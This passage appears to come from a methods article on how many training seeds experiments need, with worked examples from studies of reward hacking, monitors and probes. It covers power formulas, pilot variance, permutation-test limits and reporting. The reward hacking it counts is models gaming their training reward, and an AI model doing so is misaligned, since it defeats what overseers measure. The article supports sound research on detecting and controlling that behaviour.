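where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With the 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives of the earlier worked example, τ was about 0.006. The four seeds in the first row then become 15. If τ exceeds 0.0071, no number of seeds can detect a difference of 0.02 with 80% power.

The formula also works for rates. Feng and colleagues' disclosure rates varied across seeds with an SD of 0.185. With that much variation, a team would need 55 runs per arm to detect a change of 0.10. With five runs per arm, it would detect that change only about 12% of the time.

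Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true difference is one SD and each arm has five runs, the power is 29%, and the observed gap must reach about 1.5 observed SDs to be significant. Significant results will therefore usually exaggerate the effect, and the effect will seem to shrink in larger follow-ups.

### Where the SD comes from

Most teams estimate the SD from a small preliminary experiment, or pilot. Colas and colleagues, for example, compared two variants of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Five pilot runs of each variant gave average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with SDs of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's t-test gave *p* = 0.1. They calculated that five runs of each had a 49% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and that ten would have an 81% chance. They then ran ten of each and got *p* = 0.0037.

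Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would need 13 runs per variant. They also planned for the difference seen in the pilot, which is risky because researchers tend to follow up the pilots with the largest differences, which are usually partly luck. The gain in Feng and colleagues' shielding pilot, for example, mostly disappeared in the larger follow-ups. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

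A five-run pilot also tends to underestimate the SD. The estimate is 6% too low on average, and at least 40% too low in about one pilot in six. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a team needs 17 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 SDs with a one-sided test. If its pilot underestimated the SD by 40%, the team would plan for only seven runs per arm. It would then have about a 48% chance of detecting the difference while believing it had an 80% chance.

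With few runs, the statistical test can also produce too many false positives. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one DDPG variant, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. All the runs came from the same procedure, so every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, a bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test had a false positive rate only slightly above 5%, and the small excess was perhaps because the rewards seemed to form two clusters.

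They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap, which they would not use with fewer than 20 runs. They also recommend a significance level below 5%, at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

Twenty pilot runs are more than most language-model experiments have in total. With a smaller pilot, one precaution is to inflate the SD. If results are normally distributed, multiplying the SD from five runs by 1.56 gives a value at least as large as the true SD in 80% of pilots. The main experiment then needs 2.4 times as many seeds. With a pilot of 20 runs, the multiplier is 1.18 and the main experiment needs 40% more seeds.

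### Two published budgets

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models trained on one or a few GPUs. With a seed SD of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Many published gains are about 2 points and used only one to three seeds, so Verma concludes that most small reported gains could not be defended.

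One table in the book lists a 5-point gain from three seeds as "suggestive", but its caption describes the same result as defensible. "Suggestive" is more accurate, because three seeds per arm give only about 16% power to detect a difference of one SD.

Verma warns that the SD in the formula has to come from independent runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run and error from a finite test set don't measure how much results vary between seeds. Either could be much smaller than the seed SD, and using it would make the formula greatly underestimate the number of runs needed.

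Lowering the SD is an alternative to adding seeds. In Verma's experiments, a model whose weights were stored as 4-bit numbers had about a third the seed SD of the 16-bit version. The required number of seeds grows with the square of the SD, so it fell from 56 to about 7.

This saving applies only if both arms use the quieter setup. If one arm has an SD of σ and the other σ/3, the number of seeds needed falls only from 56 to about 31. The quieter setup may also reduce quality. Verma claimed from a single seed that 4-bit training loses no quality, but later retracted the claim. And unless both SDs come from many runs, much of the threefold difference between them could be due to chance.

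Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared training data and recipes using single runs. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured from a single run, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

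They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. At the 80% power Verma uses, the formula gives 8 and 30 seeds per arm.

Even those numbers are very uncertain, because they depend on an SD of 4.4 points estimated from three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for the true SD of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Putting those limits into their formula gives a range of 3 to about 400 seeds for the 6.3-point effect. Three runs were enough to show that single-run comparisons were unreliable, but too few to work out how many seeds a reliable comparison would need.

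The 7.7-point range is also too lenient as a threshold. The difference between two single runs has an SD of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points, so about one comparison in five would exceed 7.7 points even if there were no real effect. A single-run difference would need to be about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level, even if the SD of 4.4 were exactly right.

Other measurements of the same three models would need very different numbers of seeds. Typical reasoning length varied relatively little, at 132, 148 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, an SD of about 20 points. Detecting a 5-point change in that share would take more than 250 seeds per arm, as in the last row of the AUROC table.

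Neither budget transfers directly to small models trained by reinforcement learning with a monitor. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning on a much larger model, training it through small added matrices whose starting values changed with the seed. Verma's models are closer to these small models, but the SD of 5 points is for task scores, which can vary much less between seeds than behaviours such as reward hacking.

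### The smallest possible p-value

Some tests cannot give a significant result with few runs, however large the effect. A permutation test calculates the difference between the arms, then reassigns the runs to the arms in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) states that with *M* distinct arrangements, the p-value cannot fall below 1/*M*. In a two-sided test with arms of equal size, swapping the arms gives a difference of the same size, so the limit is 2/*M*.

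For paired runs, the test flips the sign of each difference, so *n* pairs have 2ⁿ arrangements. The table extends the limits already given for three runs against three and for five pairs:

| Runs per arm, or pairs | Smallest *p*, separate arms | Smallest *p*, paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

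The common rank tests have the same limits: the Mann–Whitney test for separate arms and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for pairs.

Testing several hypotheses requires even more seeds. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), a paper on how a network's weights change during training, ran seven tests on five paired seeds. Where all five differences had the same sign, *p* was 0.0625. Holm's correction, which limits false positives when there are many tests, multiplies the smallest of seven p-values by seven, so the lowest possible corrected p-value was 0.4375. For any of the seven tests to reach significance after the correction would have required at least nine pairs.

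*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives *p* < 0.05. The paper describes the rule as deliberately strict when seeds are few. But with five or fewer pairs, the sign-flip test can never give *p* < 0.05, so the rule would reject any improvement, however large.

A test can have a low smallest possible *p* and still have little power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, corrects its own earlier text for treating the smallest possible *p* for eight cases, 2/256, as a statement of power. In a two-sided sign test with eight pairs, seven wins and one loss give *p* = 0.07, so all eight pairs have to agree to reach *p* < 0.05. If a monitor helps in 80% of pairs, all eight will favour it only 17% of the time.

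A t-test has no such limit because it assumes that results are normally distributed. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares a new language-model design with three others, using three seeds each. Its closest reported comparison, a gap of 0.0153 in validation loss, gave *t* = −6.78 and a one-sided *p* of 0.0017. A one-sided permutation test on the same six results could not have given a *p* below 0.05. Three runs per design are too few to check the normality assumption, but the gap is about 5.5 pooled SDs, so the conclusion does not depend on a borderline p-value. Three seeds can be enough when the effect is this large compared with the noise.

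### Power when each run either hacks or does not

Counting hacked runs usually takes more seeds than comparing steady averages. Suppose that the true hacking rates behind Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on hard and easy problems are exactly the observed 100% and 60%. With ten runs per arm, Fisher's test is significant only if at most five of the easy runs hack (five give *p* = 0.033). The probability of five or fewer is

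$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.37.$$

An experiment of this size would therefore miss a real drop of 40 percentage points almost two times out of three. Power rises to 78% with 15 runs per arm and to 83% with 16.

Smaller differences between rates near the middle of the range require far more runs. If six of ten runs are hacked in one arm and three of ten in the other, Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.37. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, the experiment would need about 49 runs per arm for 80% power.

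Longer training and extra seeds draw on the same budget. Wong and colleagues' budget allowed them to extend only the easy runs to 800 steps. Ten such extensions take roughly as much computing as ten new runs of 400 steps. Adding five new runs to each arm would have raised the power of the comparison from 37% to 78%. Adding all ten to the easy arm would have raised it to only 58%, because the hard arm would have stayed small. However, the extensions answered a separate question that extra seeds at 400 steps could not have answered.

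### Spending a fixed budget

In the 2025 experiments with Qwen3-4B, a run of 200 steps with a probe attached cost about $60 in rented computing. At that price, two arms of five runs cost $600, two arms of 17 cost about $2,000, and two arms of 100 cost $12,000. Detecting a difference of a quarter of an SD would cost about $30,000. The cost of a run rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

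Pooling the SD over several arms makes small arms more informative at no extra cost. The pooled variance is the average of the arms' variances, weighted by the number of runs in each arm minus one:

$$s_p^2 = \frac{\sum_i (n_i-1)\,s_i^2}{\sum_i (n_i-1)}.$$

Pooling the SD across five arms of three runs gives ten degrees of freedom, compared with four for two arms. This reduces the gap between two arms needed to reach *p* = 0.05 from 2.27 to 1.82 SDs. It also narrows the 95% interval for the true SD, which is 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed SD with a single arm and 0.70 to 1.8 times the pooled SD with all five.

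Pooling assumes that the arms have similar SDs, which is often untrue in reward-hacking experiments. For example, hacking rates may be nearly the same across unmonitored runs because every run hacks, but vary widely across runs with a weak monitor because only half of them hack. A pooled SD would then be too small for comparing two weak monitors. A plot of all the results usually shows the problem.

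A team can also pool runs that differ in other respects if the claim is general enough. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, the only accuracy effect that held up was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes. No single pair of runs could have established it, but the comparison pooled 15 independently trained models, and a permutation test gave *p* = 0.0008.

In probe experiments, a team also has to divide its budget between cheap refits and costly retraining. If a team trains *n* models and fits *m* probes to each, the variance of the average AUROC is

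$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{retrain}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{refit}}^2}{nm}.$$

For a fixed budget, the best number of refits per model is

$$m = \frac{\sigma_{\text{refit}}}{\sigma_{\text{retrain}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of refitting}}}.$$

Suppose retraining has an SD of 0.03 and costs $60, while refitting has an SD of 0.01 and costs 10 cents. The formula gives about eight refits per model. They cut the number of models the team has to train by only about 9%, and unlimited refits would cut it by no more than 10%. Refits are worth doing because they are nearly free, but most of the budget should go to new models.

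When both arms share seeds or models, the planning formula uses the SD of the paired differences, *s*_d, and gives about 8(*s*_d/Δ)² pairs, plus two for a small sample. *hacktrace* compared two penalties for cheating over seven paired seeds. Models trained with one penalty solved 4.7 points more of the held-out problems honestly, with an interval from −1.9 to 11.4. If that is a t-interval, the differences had an SD of about 7 points, and detecting a true gain of 4.7 points would take about 20 pairs. A bootstrap interval is narrower for the same data, so if the paper used one, the SD is closer to 10 points and it would take closer to 35 pairs.

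### Adding seeds after looking at the results

Teams often train a few seeds, look at the results and add more if the p-value is promising. This raises the false-positive rate, because each test is another chance for noise to produce a p-value below the threshold. If a team tests after 5, 10, 15 and 20 seeds per arm and stops at the first *p* below 0.05, it will find a difference in about 13% of experiments where none exists. Requiring a *p* below about 0.018 at all four tests brings the overall rate back to about 5%.

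A team can avoid this problem if its rule for adding runs ignores the difference between the arms. It can train five runs per arm, use their pooled SD in the power formula, and then train the number of runs the formula gives. This raises the false-positive rate only slightly, because the decision to continue does not depend on which arm is ahead. The team has to choose the difference it wants to detect before it starts.

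Adding seeds only to the arms with disappointing results biases the comparison, much as stopping at a good p-value does, because the extra runs can correct unlucky results but leave lucky ones unchecked. After a five-seed pilot, *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) avoided this by increasing every condition, including the controls, to thirty seeds. Where a condition had too few usable runs for a signed-rank test to reach significance, the paper reported the result as undetermined rather than as a failure.

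### What 3, 5, 10 and 20 seeds can support

The table shows what each number of seeds per arm can detect with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The third column uses the SD of 0.185 from Feng and colleagues' disclosure rates. The fourth assumes that every unmonitored run hacks and shows how low the true hacking rate with a monitor must be for Fisher's test to distinguish it from 100%. The last column gives the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the hacking rate when no run in an arm hacks.

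| Seeds per arm | Detectable difference, in SDs | Detectable difference in disclosure rate | Detectable hacking rate with a monitor | Upper limit if no run hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.57 | None | 71% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.37 | About 17% | 52% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.25 | About 42% | 31% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.17 | About 69% | 17% |

Three seeds can be enough to show that a procedure is unreliable, because it takes only one run that disagrees with the others. They can also be enough to establish a very large effect, such as the improved judge's effect in Wong and colleagues' biography task, if the measurement varies little between seeds. They are too few to establish a difference in the number of hacked runs.

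Five seeds are enough to compare probes when the SD is about 0.01 and the AUROC difference is at least 0.02, provided the test set is large enough. When counting hacked runs, five seeds can confirm that a monitor works only if it works nearly every time. A paired signed-rank test needs at least six seeds.

With ten seeds, a team can detect the effect of a monitor that prevents hacking in most runs, but will usually miss the effect of one that prevents it in 40% of runs. Twenty seeds give a usable estimate of the SD, so they are a good pilot for later experiments with the same procedure, but the team would still usually miss a change of 0.10 in disclosure.

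Verma accepts a single seed for measurements such as processing speed, where repeated batches within the run show how precise the figure is, but requires more than one for a small gain in accuracy or any claim that a method is stable.

### What to report

A reader can judge whether the seeds were sufficient if a paper gives:

- the result of every run, listed by seed, including runs that collapsed
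- what the seed changed (data order, sampling, starting weights, training examples) and what stayed fixed
- the number of runs per arm, how the team chose it, and any runs it added after seeing results
- the difference between the arms with a 95% interval, and whether the test treated the runs as paired
- the smallest difference that the experiment could detect with 80% power
- the number of positive and negative test examples, and the standard error they contribute
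- the rule for counting a run as hacked or collapsed, and whether the team fixed it in advance
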